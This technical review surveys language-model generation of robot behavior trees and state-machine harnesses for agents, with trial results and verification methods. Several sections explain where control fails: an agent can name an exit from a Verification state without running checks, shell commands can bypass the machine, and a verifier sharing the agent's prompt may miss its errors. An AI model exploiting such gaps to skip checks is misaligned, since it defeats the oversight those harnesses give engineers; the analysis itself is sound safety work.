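In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could perform. For "call the elevator", one tree sent the robot somewhere to wait. When the request was to ask a person's name, the agents replied to the user in conversation instead of writing a tree. Once, Gemma wrote a tree that referred to a television, an entrance and a lab that did not exist in the simulated world.

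The validator can reject the invented television because the name is not in the robot's vocabulary, but it cannot detect the problem with the elevator tree, which uses real skills with real parameters. The robot would drive to the elevator, wait and return success, and the user might reasonably believe that the elevator was on its way. Sonnet was no better than Gemma at refusing on the Panther, although it wrote much better trees for the possible tasks in simulation. Salfity and colleagues accept that the system also needs to check whether the tree matches the request. They suggest that a language model could summarize the tree in plain words before the robot runs it. A summary such as "Drive to the elevator and wait" would alert most users, provided it described the tree and not the original request.

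### Trees generated from images

Both trials so far relied on text for any description of the scene. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can use a photograph of what is in front of the robot.

Battistini and colleagues trained three such models, with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters, on recorded robot episodes. GPT-5 mini wrote a tree for each episode from nine of its frames. The small models then learned to write the same tree from the first frame alone, since a robot has to plan before it acts. Before training, none of the three produced a tree that BehaviorTree.CPP could run, although 83% of Qwen2.5-VL's files were well-formed XML. After training, the two larger models produced runnable trees for all 228 test examples.

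The 4-billion-parameter model had an 87% success rate on 15 household tasks in a simulator. The simulator tests the plan separately from the rest of the robot. "Navigate to" teleports the robot to its target, and "grasp" attaches the object to its hand, so obstacles can't block the robot and objects can't slip. Two features of the data also made the job easier than it would be in an unfamiliar home. Two-thirds of the training trees are plain sequences like the one for the teapot, and the list of permitted actions in each training example contains only those that the correct tree uses, not all 22 in the library.

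Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, trained Pixtral-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, without recordings of real robots. For the training data, they generated 10,000 images of colored blocks and cylinders on a table, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an instruction and a tree for each image. The trees use smaller actions than those of the other systems. "Pick up the block" becomes moving to a point above the block, moving down, closing the gripper and moving back up, and each action has a condition that tests whether it worked.

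They tested the models on 20 instructions with photographs of real tables.

| Model | Example tree in the prompt | Readable JSON | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | one | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | one | 100% | 100% |
| Pixtral-12B, untrained | none | 0% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B, 5,000 training examples | none | 90% | 50% |
| Pixtral-12B, 8,000 training examples | none | 100% | 70% |
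| Pixtral-12B, 10,000 training examples | none | 100% | 100% |

The zeros for GPT-5 and Gemini come more from an unfamiliar file format than from poor planning. The researchers had designed their own JSON notation, and without an example the models answered in prose or added fields that the interpreter does not accept. With one example, Gemini reached 100%. The last two rows again show that a valid file can contain a tree that fails at the task. With 8,000 training examples, Pixtral already wrote every file correctly, with no missing or extra fields, but 30% of its trees failed.

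The fully trained model's trees also ran on two different robot arms without a failure, on tasks like those in training. Adami and colleagues then tried tasks that were not, and the model kept to the format while the plans went wrong:

- **Swapping two cylinders.** The arm can hold one object at a time, so it has to put the first cylinder down at a spare position before it moves the second. The model's tree picked up the green cylinder and took it straight to the place where the yellow one was still standing.
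- **A suction gripper.** The researchers replaced the gripper actions in the skill list with actions for a vacuum. The model adopted the new names but switched the vacuum on while the arm was still in its home position, before it had touched anything.
- **Objects that were not there.** Asked to put a black object on a white one when the scene had neither, the model invented the labels "black_cylinder_0" and "white_cube_1" and wrote a correctly formatted tree for them.

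Adami and colleagues regard the third case as intrinsically safe because the first condition that tests the invented object's position would fail, and the tree would halt before the arm moved. This is open to some doubt, because their example tree puts the position test and the move under a parallel node, which ticks both. The arm therefore stays still only if the move action also rejects an unknown label. A simpler protection is to compare every label in the tree with the list of objects before the run. The researchers did this for their training data and found two errors in 10,000 trees. This check would not have stopped the swap or the suction tree, because all their labels were real.

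A tree can also use camera images while it runs. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, by Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, the model writes conditions as free text, such as whether a cup is empty, and a vision-language model evaluates them from the images. No code defines what these conditions mean, so a model checker has to allow for either result on any tick.

### Checking what a generated tree does

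Model checking tools such as BehaVerify, from Serbinowska and colleagues, could test generated trees before they run, but the trials of BTGenBot-2, the robot contract and Pixtral did not use such a tool. Adami and colleagues checked their trees by hand and list automatic checks with linear temporal logic as future work.

Much of the necessary model could come from the skill library, which already lists the actions. Some useful properties are the same for every task. For example, the formula G (pick → ¬holding) would forbid the robot to pick up an object while holding another, and it adds one yes-no variable to the model. A similar formula would require contact before suction. Without templates, 50 of Gemma's valid trees failed across both task sets, and 37 of them ended in failure, an error or a timeout. The published categories do not show how many of these came from a broken precondition,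 so it is unclear how many failures a short list of general properties would prevent.

The remaining 13 trees finished without reaching the goal. Catching such trees before a run requires a property written for the particular task, which a language model might write. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models turn plans in ordinary language into formal models and properties, which a model checker then compared. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3% on a simplified set of planning problems. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed errors. Behavior trees don't need a language model to produce the formal model, since existing tools can translate them. The risk is in having a language model write the property. If the language model reads "the pantry, then the fridge" as "both" when it writes the tree and again when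 it writes the property, the bread tree with the extra sequence will pass.

A failed check also has to reach the model in a form it can use. *INPROVF* (2025), which has language models repair robot controllers, converts the checker's formal result into a short plain-language explanation, such as which proposed skill violates which safety rule. *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT as a Pre-Planner Bridging Priors and Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation instead of proof. Its system searches many candidate trees and judges them by simulated runs and language models' votes. Simulation would expose many of the failures in the Gemma trials, but only in the situations it covers.

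In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dong, Huang and Han (2026) avoid the problem of untrustworthy trees by not using a language model. Their algorithm takes a model of the workspace and a formal specification with time limits, and builds a tree that provably satisfies the specification in that model. They demonstrated it on a real quadcopter with six specifications. However, the user has to write the requirements in formal logic, which instructions in everyday language were supposed to make unnecessary.

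## Attempts to go beyond a fixed set of skills

A plan built from a fixed skill library fails in situations its author did not foresee. If a mug is where the robot has to put something down and no branch deals with mugs, the tree can only return failure. Researchers have tried three remedies: extending the tree after a failure, leaving part of the plan open until the robot is at work, and having a language model write new skills. Each successive remedy gives the robot more freedom and preserves fewer of the checks made on the original plan.

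### Extending the tree after a failure

*Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2024) presents BETR-XP-LLM, a system that combines a language model with an automated planner. The language model, a version of GPT-4, turns an instruction into goal conditions. The planner has a list of skills, each with its effects and the preconditions that must hold before it can work. It works backward from the goal and adds a skill for every condition that does not yet hold. If the list lacks a precondition, the planner produces a tree that looks complete but fails on the robot.

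One of the examples is "put the blue cube on the green cube", with a red cube sitting on the blue one. The repair goes like this:

1. The robot tries to grasp the blue cube, and the software reports "No collision free path found".
2. The software sends the language model this message, a list of objects, a short description of the scene and the conditions it may choose from.
3. The language model answers that nothing may be on top of the blue cube.
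4. The software inserts this as the first precondition of the grasp.
5. The planner finds a skill that makes the condition true, which is grasping the red cube.
6. The gripper is now full, so the existing precondition "gripper empty" fails, and the planner adds an action that puts the red cube down.

In simplified form, the repaired tree looks like this, with the additions marked:

```
Fallback
├── Blue cube on green cube?
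└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Holding blue cube?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Fallback                      (new)
    │       │   ├── Nothing on blue cube?     (new)
    │       │   └── Grasp red cube            (new)
    │       ├── Fallback                      (new)
    │       │   ├── Gripper empty?
    │       │   └── Put red cube down         (new)
    │       └── Grasp blue cube
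    └── Place blue cube on green cube
```

The new precondition has to come first. If it came after "Gripper empty?", the tick would go straight from grasping the red cube to grasping the blue one, with the gripper still full. The change is permanent, so the robot can handle the next blocked cube without calling the language model.

Styrud and colleagues tested the diagnosis on ten scenarios, including these:

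| Task | Error message | What the robot had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Put a plate in the cupboard | torque limit exceeded | unlock the cupboard |
| Bring a banana | the banana is not in the dictionary | find the banana |
| Bring coffee to the table | coffee not found | make coffee |
| Sweep the floor | the floor is not clean after sweeping | pick up the mop |

The language model identified the missing preconditions in all ten runs of every scenario. It also suggested sensible values for missing parameters, such as an average grip force of 5.3 newtons for an egg and 37.2 for a hammer. But it chose preconditions from a list that already contained the right answer, and repeated success in ten scenarios is weak evidence that it would succeed in others. The tests involved at most a few dozen objects and conditions. The researchers also ran some of the tasks on a real two-armed robot, where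 the vision software tended to mistake stacked cubes for one multicolored block. They did not study cases where the robot lacks the necessary skill.

*Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that use software tools. After repeated failures, the agent can add a missing prerequisite to the top of its goal stack. Like the plan for nested crates, this stack needs a depth limit before a checker can list all the agent's states.

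The expanded tree needs a new check. Biggar and colleagues prove when a designer can skip one after replacing part of a reactive plan. Let φ_old and φ_new be formulas in linear temporal logic that describe what the old and new parts guarantee about the world. Every property verified for the whole plan still holds if two conditions are met:

- φ_new implies φ_old, so the new part guarantees at least as much as the old one.
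- The new part returns success and failure in exactly the same situations as the old one.

The cube repair fails the second condition. With a red cube in the way, the old subtree returned failure, while the new one returns running and clears the obstacle. The repair may also fail the first condition, because the old subtree never moved the red cube. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the old properties may still hold, but somebody has to check them again.

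That check is the same kind as before. "Grasp" and "put down" are existing skills, so a designer who has modelled them can reuse those models but has to add a variable for whether something is on the blue cube. Styrud and colleagues include formal verification as an optional step in their design but report no results from it.

The failure also casts doubt on older proofs. If the designer's model assumed that a grasp always works when the gripper is empty, any proof that the robot eventually delivers the cube relied on that false assumption. It may also affect other trees that use the skill. Safety proofs that allowed the grasp to fail at any time are unaffected.

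### Leaving part of the plan open

Ratnayake and colleagues object to writing the whole plan in advance, because people would have to foresee every condition the robot might meet. In their "generative partially specified" state machine, a language model adds parts to the plan while the robot is working.

| Part | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, called runners | developers | before the task |
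| Four ways to connect skills: in sequence, as recovery, or in parallel until one or all finish | developers | before the task |
| Parser and validator | developers | before the task |
| First plan | loaded from a file | at startup |
| Later plans, with the parameters of each skill | a language model | during the task |

The first plan can contain skills that collect information for a prompt, such as the robot's capabilities and its new task, and a skill that requests the next plan from the language model. The validator compares the model's XML output with the robot's capabilities, and the execution software, called Fabric, connects the skills. Each skill emits an event when it starts, stops, succeeds or fails, and these events trigger other skills.

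A plan does not have to cover every event. If an event has no connection, Fabric can ignore it or send it to a fallback called "give up", which leads to "regenerate", a request for another plan. For example, if the robot finds a door locked and the plan has no rule for locked doors, the failure can lead to a new plan instead of ending the task. Fabric can also load the next plan while the current one is running.

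Ratnayake and colleagues tested plan generation on five navigation tasks, from driving to one point to visiting four points with four alternatives in case some were unreachable. They compared Fabric's prompts with those of the first BTGenBot, using the same language models for both. Three human evaluators judged the plans, which the researchers also ran in simulation. These are the combined results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5:

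| Prompt | Successful Fabric plans | Successful BTGenBot trees |
|---|---|---|
| Without an example plan | 126 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
| With one example plan | 145 of 149 | 150 of 150 |

The second row does not support the researchers' conclusion that state machines are easier for language models to write, since one example removed the difference. Fabric's prompt describes its own XML elements, so the difference in the first row may reflect how well each prompt explains its notation. Both systems did badly with small local models, at 10% for Fabric and 13% for BTGenBot. Some of these models just returned the example from Fabric's prompt.

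These figures don't measure the benefit of leaving the plan open, because the tasks named the alternative points in advance and didn't require a new plan after a surprise. The researchers also ran the full system on a wheeled robot with three harder tasks, including one to ask a person's name and go to a different place if nobody was there. They present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate. Generation time would also matter during a task, since GPT-5 took 16 to 20 seconds per plan and GPT-4.1 took a little over two.

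They chose a state machine partly because they think a behavior tree must be in memory as a whole. However, py-trees and BTGenBot-2 can both insert subtrees during a run. Izzo and colleagues report that BTGenBot-2 completed 98% of its tasks with error recovery and one example in the prompt.

Static validation still works for an open plan, because the validator can examine each new part before it runs. Model checking is harder because a proof about the current plan does not cover the next one, which does not exist yet. Capping plan length makes the number of possible plans finite, but 20 steps chosen from ten skills give 10²⁰ sequences.

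A designer could instead check a single state machine in which any skill can follow any other. A safety property that holds for this machine holds for every plan the language model could write with those skills, but few useful properties would hold. For example, "never grasp an object while holding another" fails because the machine allows two grasps in a row. The designer could restore this property by preventing the grasp skill from starting when the gripper is full, so the guarantee would come from the skill rather than the plan. Proving that the task eventually ends would also require a limit on the number of new plans, because otherwise the robot could keep abandoning plans and generating new ones forever.

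### Writing new skills

Sometimes a robot cannot complete a task with any arrangement of its existing skills. For example, it may have to put a peg in a hole that contains an object its gripper cannot pick up. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) extends BETR-XP-LLM to such cases. The system gives GPT-4o camera images and a graph of where the objects are. Like BETR-XP-LLM, it can add a missing precondition, but it can also propose a new skill such as "push", with a name, a code template, preconditions and effects. The proposal may use only conditions already defined for the robot, so that the planner can fit the new skill into a tree.

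Ahmad and colleagues tested the system on 16 failure cases with a real robot arm, ten times each, and report success in every run. Checking the plan only before execution succeeded in 31.25% of runs, equivalent to five of the 16 cases. Checking only during execution also reached 100%, so the earlier check saved time and calls to GPT-4o but did not raise the success rate. The system raised no false alarms in ten fault-free runs of each task. The researchers scored whether the suggested skill was the right one and left quality checks on generated skills to future work.

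In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) go further and have a coding agent write both the tree and all the code beneath it. The agent is Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the robot is Pepper, a wheeled humanoid. The agent writes the tree in Playful, a scripting language whose rules connect conditions to actions, and the leaf nodes in Python. Its context contains a description of Playful, a tutorial and the reference for Pepper's programming interface, but no ready-made skills.

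The researchers asked the agent for two behaviors. A "greeter" approaches people and waves, stays near its post and recharges when its battery is low. A "guardian" patrols around a location and politely keeps people away from it. The agent filled in details that the instructions left out, such as how to search for people. It produced working versions of both behaviors in a single pass. It also built the greeter in six steps, one instruction at a time, without substantially restructuring the script.

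In early trials, the agent tended to put decisions in the Python code instead of the script, so an expert wrote guidelines requiring, among other things, that the script describe the behavior fully and show the safety constraints. Berenz and colleagues then compared programs written with and without the guidelines.

| Measure | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Logical elements in the scripts | 76 | 40 |
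| Logical elements in the Python code | 19 | 41 |
| Share of the guardian's Python code reused from the greeter | 61% | 15% |

Both versions worked, so watching the robot would not have revealed the difference. A checking program that reads only the script would find 80% of the logical elements with the guidelines and about half without them. Even with the guidelines, the Python code contains 11 behavioral conditions and five places where it writes to memory.

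Playful scripts also differ from ordinary behavior trees in that the order of their rules does not matter, which makes them harder to model. If two actions need the same part of the robot, such as its head, the one with the higher priority runs, and priorities can change as the robot moves. The scripts written with the guidelines contain 56 priority assignments, which resemble the ratings that Bungie abandoned for Halo 2. The comparison covers only two simple behaviors on one robot, and Berenz and colleagues report no formal verification.

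Letting the language model write new skills weakens every check discussed so far. A static validator no longer protects against an invented skill such as "boil" if the language model can add it to the library. A model checker can use the effects that the language model lists for the skill, but any proof then depends on that list, and neither the list nor the skill's code has been tested.

Some properties of a behavior tree still hold after a new skill such as "push" is added. If the tree tests whether the gripper is empty immediately before each grasp, the robot will never start a grasp with a full gripper, whatever "push" does. This assumes that the sensor is right and that nothing fills the gripper between the test and the grasp. A designer can confirm such properties by checking them in a model where the new skill can return any status and change any variable. The property "the peg eventually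 ends up in the hole" would fail this check because it depends on "push" moving the obstacle. It is no longer established until somebody verifies or thoroughly tests the new code.

### Containing an unverified skill

A designer can also build the tree so that some guarantees do not depend on the new skill working. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, prove this for learned controllers, but the proof does not use the fact that the controller was learned. Their tree has three parts:

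```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Is the robot safe?
│   └── Emergency subtree
├── Fallback
│   ├── Is there time left?
│   └── Proven subtree
└── New subtree
```

The new subtree runs only while the robot is safe and has time left. If the robot gets too close to danger, such as a cliff edge, the emergency subtree moves it away. If the new subtree takes too long, an older subtree that is known to work finishes the job. Sprague and Ögren prove that the whole tree avoids the danger and reaches its goal in bounded time, under these conditions:

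- The emergency subtree always brings the robot back to safety and takes over at a distance greater than d from the point where it could no longer do so.
- The other subtrees cannot change the robot's state by more than d in one time step.
- The proven subtree reaches the goal in bounded time, and the emergency subtree does not keep interrupting it.

A robot that has a top speed of half a meter per second and runs ten ticks per second travels at most 5 centimeters per tick. The motor controller can enforce that limit whatever the new code does. The new code must also return promptly on every tick, or it delays the next safety test.

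When a skill is entirely missing, there is no proven subtree to fall back on, so the tree loses its middle branch and is no longer guaranteed to reach the goal. It is still guaranteed to avoid the danger, because Sprague and Ögren prove this separately for any second subtree that respects the step limit. This guarantee helps only with dangers that the robot can measure in time, for example by its distance from an edge.

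### Too narrow, or small enough to review

Ratnayake and colleagues treat the need for these remedies as evidence that fixed plans are too narrow for long tasks among people. Ahmad and colleagues' results partly support this view, because checking and correcting the plan in advance resolved fewer than a third of the failures. Once an agent may write arbitrary Python for the tree's leaves, the finite format covers only the top layer of the robot's behavior.

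Styrud and colleagues conclude the opposite. They argue that a tree lets people verify the robot's policy before it runs, whereas with a system that queries a language model at every step, they would have to check every answer. The cube repair supports this view, because it changes a few nodes in one place and a reviewer can read the change in a minute.

Much of the narrowness comes from the skill library, not the tree or state machine. The cube repair used the same kinds of node as the original tree, and adding a "push" skill requires no new control node. An agent that writes the leaves itself still faces a fixed limit, but at a lower level. Pepper's agent could use only the functions in the robot's programming interface, so it could invent a stop gesture but could not add a new sensor.

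Whether people review such changes well is a separate question. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, had 60 people build trees for simulated tasks such as setting a table, with 15 minutes per task. Most participants were engineering or computing students or professional programmers. An assistant, which included BETR-XP-LLM's repair step, suggested trees that participants could simulate, edit or reject. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a tree that does nothing and 100 is the best result any participant achieved.

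| Who built the tree | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Person without the assistant | 30.2 |
| Person with the assistant, without its language model | 39.9 |
| Person with the assistant, without its planner | 43.4 |
| Assistant alone, after a person had set the goal | 88.1 |
| Person with the full assistant | 91.1 |

People improved on the assistant's own trees by only three points. Even trees of about 15 nodes were difficult for some participants, one of whom wrote "Hard to grasp how BT works". Some rejected a suggestion that solved the task, tried to do better by hand and ended with no solution. The study measured how well the finished trees performed. None of the suggestions were made deliberately harmful, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would catch a harmful change.

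## State machines that direct language-model agents

A language model that writes software or runs calculations can act in the wrong order, for example by delivering a program before testing it. Developers can control the order with a finite-state machine. Each state has a prompt, a list of permitted tools and conditions for leaving, and the model works freely within the state. The surrounding program, called a harness, supplies the prompts, runs the tools and tracks the current state.

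This approach goes back to *StateFlow* (2024), which separates "process grounding", handled through states and transitions, from "sub-task solving", handled through actions within a state. Either fixed rules or the language model can determine the next state, but a person who understands the task has to design the state machine and write the prompts. Richard Kelley's Dendron library (2024) is a counterpart that uses behavior trees.

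### One machine in full

Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, put such a machine around Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it could operate Abaqus, a program that engineers use to calculate how structures bend, heat up or vibrate. Before any modelling starts, the system agrees on a specification and a plan with a human engineer. The plan divides the work into steps, such as defining the geometry, and describes how to check each one. An "execution agent" then takes each step through this machine:

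| State | What happens | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (start of each step) | the language model writes a script for the step | script written → Verification |
| Verification | it runs the script on a temporary copy of the simulation and checks the result | checks pass → save the step, then Generation for the next step, or finish after the last; a check fails → Refinement; engineer needed → Ask human |
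| Refinement | it revises the script | script revised → Verification |
| Ask human | the engineer answers a question or reviews the work | reply → Verification |
| Exception | the run pauses because the agent itself has failed | recovery → the interrupted state |

Any state can lead to the Exception state. After a fixed number of failed attempts at a step, the agent must ask the engineer, who can allow more attempts or end the run.

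Verification checks that the script runs without errors and that the resulting model represents the right physics. To check the physics, the language model reads back properties such as the number of elements and inspects rendered images to see, for example, whether a load points the right way.

The machine also controls how much text the language model processes. In *StateFlow*, the conversation keeps growing as the agent moves between states. MarkovSim discards the conversation each time it enters Generation, Verification or Refinement. The harness then writes a new prompt with the current state, the current step of the plan and an inventory of the simulation so far, while records of earlier attempts stay on disk. These prompts were about 11,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the context never exceeded 55,000 tokens, even in a run with more than 1,100 model calls.

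Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, with the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 playing the engineer. Of the 18 runs, 16 came within 10% of the published answer. The researchers did not run the same language model without the state machine, so the score does not measure how much the state machine helped.

### What listing the states establishes

Several properties follow from the table alone, whatever the language model does inside each state:

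- **Order.** The harness saves a step only on the way out of Verification, and a script revised in Refinement has to go back there.
- **Permissions.** The language model can call the documentation search only in Verification.
- **Endings.** A run finishes after the last step or when the engineer ends it. It can also stay paused in Exception, or continue indefinitely if the engineer keeps allowing more attempts.

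But the language model decides whether the checks have passed. It leaves a state by naming the next one, and the harness confirms that the machine has an arrow to that state. The language model could therefore follow a permitted arrow out of Verification without running any checks. The machine requires a visit to Verification, but not the checks themselves. A model checker would have to allow for the language model taking any exit from Verification at any time.

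Both failed runs followed the state machine correctly. In one, two steps used inconsistent units. The fault appeared only when the agent extracted the results, and the agent damaged the saved simulation while trying to repair it. In the other, the agent reported a stress with the right magnitude but the wrong sign, and the error passed both layers of verification and the engineer's review. Across all 18 runs, verification missed eight faults at the step where they occurred, and the agent later repaired seven of them. Lei and colleagues recommend adding deterministic checks that compare steps. If the harness ran such a check and blocked the exit on failure, the language model could not skip it.

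Broad tools also weaken the guarantee about order. The execution agent can run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A command issued in Generation could change the saved simulation without going through Verification, unless something outside the state machine protects the file. Robot plans have less of this problem because their leaves can call only the actions in the skill library.

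### Rules and language models at the exits

Developers can rely less on the language model's judgment by using ordinary code for some decisions. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which state machines can be hierarchical and either a rule or a language model can choose each transition. If only one transition is available, the harness takes it without calling the language model.

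One state machine answers questions about objects in a scene. If the language model classifies a question as a counting question, it lists the matching objects and a program counts them. Another machine writes code. The model first writes tests and then a function, and the harness returns the function if it passes every test. Otherwise, the model tries again. If the attempts run out, the harness returns the function that passed the most tests. Listing the machine's possible endings therefore shows that it can return code that failed a test. Even code that passed every test may be wrong, because the model wrote the tests.

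Chen and colleagues compared these two machines, and a third that picks out class names for a software design, against prompting the same language models directly. All scores are percentages.

| Language model | Code, direct | Code, machine | Class names, direct | Class names, machine | Questions, direct | Questions, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 85.4 | 88.8 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
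| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 90.2 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.1 | 85.4 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8 | 90.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| A model chosen for the task | 89.8 | 91.3 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 84.7 |

The machine did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The published average gains are 3.25 points for code, 6.58 for class names and 2.56 for questions, but the averages for code and questions exclude the language models that did not improve. Across all five models, the average gains are about 2.4 points for code, 6.6 for class names and 1.1 for questions.

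The largest gains came on class names, for which software engineers have an established procedure that the machine could be modeled on. On the other two tasks, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the machine than without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger language models may already handle such tasks well, and note that they developed the machines using smaller models. All of these models are now old, so the benefit for current models could be quite different.

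The design of the machine also affects the number of calls. The code-writing machine, which keeps its tests after a failure, needed about half as many calls as a similar machine that writes new tests for each attempt.

### Machines designed by a language model

Drawing a state machine for every kind of task takes work, so *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a language model to do it. From a general description such as "develop software", the model designs a team of agents and a state machine that determines which agent acts. Each state has an agent, an instruction, a list of agents that receive the result, and exit conditions written in ordinary language.

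A second call to a language model, the "condition verifier", compares the agent's output with the state's transition conditions. It can send the task forward, send it back to an earlier state, or keep it in the same state and give the agent feedback. A limit on the number of transitions ends runs that make no progress.

The first draft of a machine often had too many states, so MetaAgent takes the states in pairs and asks a language model whether their agents' roles are distinct enough to keep separate. If not, it merges the states and their prompts, and it repeats this until no more pairs can be merged. The standard procedure for removing redundant states in automata theory merges two states only if no sequence of inputs could reveal a difference between them. MetaAgent's merging has no such guarantee and can change what the system does, so a designer should check the merged machine rather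 than the draft.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on four kinds of task, then removed one feature at a time. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best other system | MetaAgent | Without merging | Without returning to earlier states | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories that include trivia answers | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
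| Training machine-learning models | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.72 | – |
| Developing software | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.35 | – |

On the two text tasks, MetaAgent's lead disappears without its search engine and code interpreter, so the state machine alone does not explain it. The evidence for the state machine is stronger in software development, where MetaAgent passed 17 of 20 checks and MetaGPT, which uses a fixed sequence of roles designed by people, passed seven. When Zhang and colleagues removed the transitions to earlier states, MetaAgent also passed only seven, because the tester could no longer send a bug back to the programmer. The test included just five small programs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

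The language model inside the states seems to matter more than the one that designs them. On the machine-learning tasks, replacing the designer with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.46, and replacing the model that does the work lowers it to 0.31. (These averages come from the five individual scores, since the published ones appear to divide by six.)

A program could easily check the order of states in each new machine before it is used, for example to confirm that every path to the end goes through the tester, but it could not establish that the tester's verdict is right. The condition verifier has the same system prompt as the agent it judges, plus the exit conditions, so the two may make the same mistakes. Earlier systems looked for fixed strings in the output, a condition that a checker can represent exactly. Zhang and colleagues chose the verifier because they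 consider fixed strings too rigid for complex tasks.

### Finite, but far too large to check

A language model is in one sense already a finite-state machine. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that the two are equivalent if the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, has a fixed maximum length. The paper credits the result to earlier work by Delétang and colleagues. The proof has two directions:

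- **A language model can imitate any finite-state machine.** A context of two tokens is enough, one for the machine's current state and one for its input. The language model's next token is the machine's next state.
- **A finite-state machine can imitate any such language model.** The machine has one state for every possible context. When a new token arrives, the oldest one drops out, and the machine moves to the state for the resulting context.

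The proof assumes that the language model always produces the same token from the same context. If the model samples tokens at random, each state can have several successors, but the number of states is still finite.

With a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens and a context of 10⁵ tokens, there are (10⁵)^(10⁵) = 10^500,000 possible contexts, which is too many to check one by one. Even nuXmv's decision diagrams would not help, because the formula for how the context changes would be the entire neural network. Checking the system is therefore impractical even though it is finite.

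MarkovSim's execution machine is easy to check because its five states leave out nearly all the detail of the language model's context. The "Verification" state, for example, covers every context the model could have while the machine is in that state. Proofs about the machine therefore hold only for what the harness enforces in all of those contexts, such as which state can come next.

The equivalence also covers only the language model, and agents usually have outside memory. Viriyasuthee proves that an agent with a finite context can simulate any Turing machine if it can read and rewrite an unlimited external record. A more restricted agent, which breaks tasks into subtasks and returns to each parent task when the subtask is done, is equivalent to a finite-state machine with a stack. A robot needs this kind of memory to close nested crates in the right order. MarkovSim's agent keeps its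 records in files. A real disk is finite, but a single gigabyte can be filled in about 10^2,400,000,000 different ways.

### Machines that gain states during a task

All the machines described so far have states that are fixed before the task begins. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with a fixed machine is stuck if it meets something none of its states describes. They make the same criticism of behavior trees, although some robot systems insert new subtrees during a run.

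Their experiment adapts a test from child psychology. A detector lights up when the right objects are on it, and the agent has to work out which objects matter and whether it needs all of them or just one. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after the agent has activated the detector a set number of times. An agent that keeps experimenting can discover the change, but one that answers immediately will give the old rule.

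Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The **plain agent** had only a description of the task.
- The **fixed machine** had four states: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer.
- The **growing machine** started with the same four states and could add up to four more. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the evidence for each of four surprises from 0 to 10. If the rating for "the rule has changed" reached 6, the harness added a state for investigating the change and sent the agent a message about it.

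In the hardest version, the new rule required three particular objects out of five. Each agent had 50 runs.

| Agent | Correct answers | Answered just after the change, without seeing its effect | Correct among runs that continued after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35 | 7 | 22 of 30 |
| Fixed machine | 34 | 14 | 31 of 33 |
| Growing machine | 45 | 3 | 41 of 43 |

The remaining runs ended with correct answers before the rule changed. The fixed machine helped the agent find the new rule if it kept experimenting, but it also led more runs to stop just after the change. The growing machine mostly prevented those early answers. It is unclear whether the new state or the message did this, because no agent received one without the other.

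The advantage was also narrow. With an easier second rule, the plain agent was right in 87.3% of 110 runs and the growing machine in 89.1%. It brought no reliable benefit when the detector worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered. The researchers adopted the measure in the last column only after they saw the problem of early answers in an earlier run.

A machine that grows in this way can still be checked, because Alderete and colleagues fixed the possible additions at design time and the harness can add each one only once. As with the temporary impulses in Halo 2, a designer could include all eight states from the start and use four yes-no variables to record which additions are active, giving 16 combinations. The researchers accept that a fixed machine could include every addition, but they prefer to keep the starting machine small. They do not study agents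 that learn from experience to expect new kinds of change, which they leave to future work. If an agent could invent its own states, a designer could not list them in advance.

### Automata that describe an agent

A developer can also build an automaton from records of what an agent has done. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, do this for agents that fix software, browse the web and serve customers. The method amounts to four steps:

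1. Reduce each message in a record to an activity, such as "search" or "edit".
2. Make one state for each activity, plus a starting state.
3. Draw an arrow wherever one activity directly followed another.
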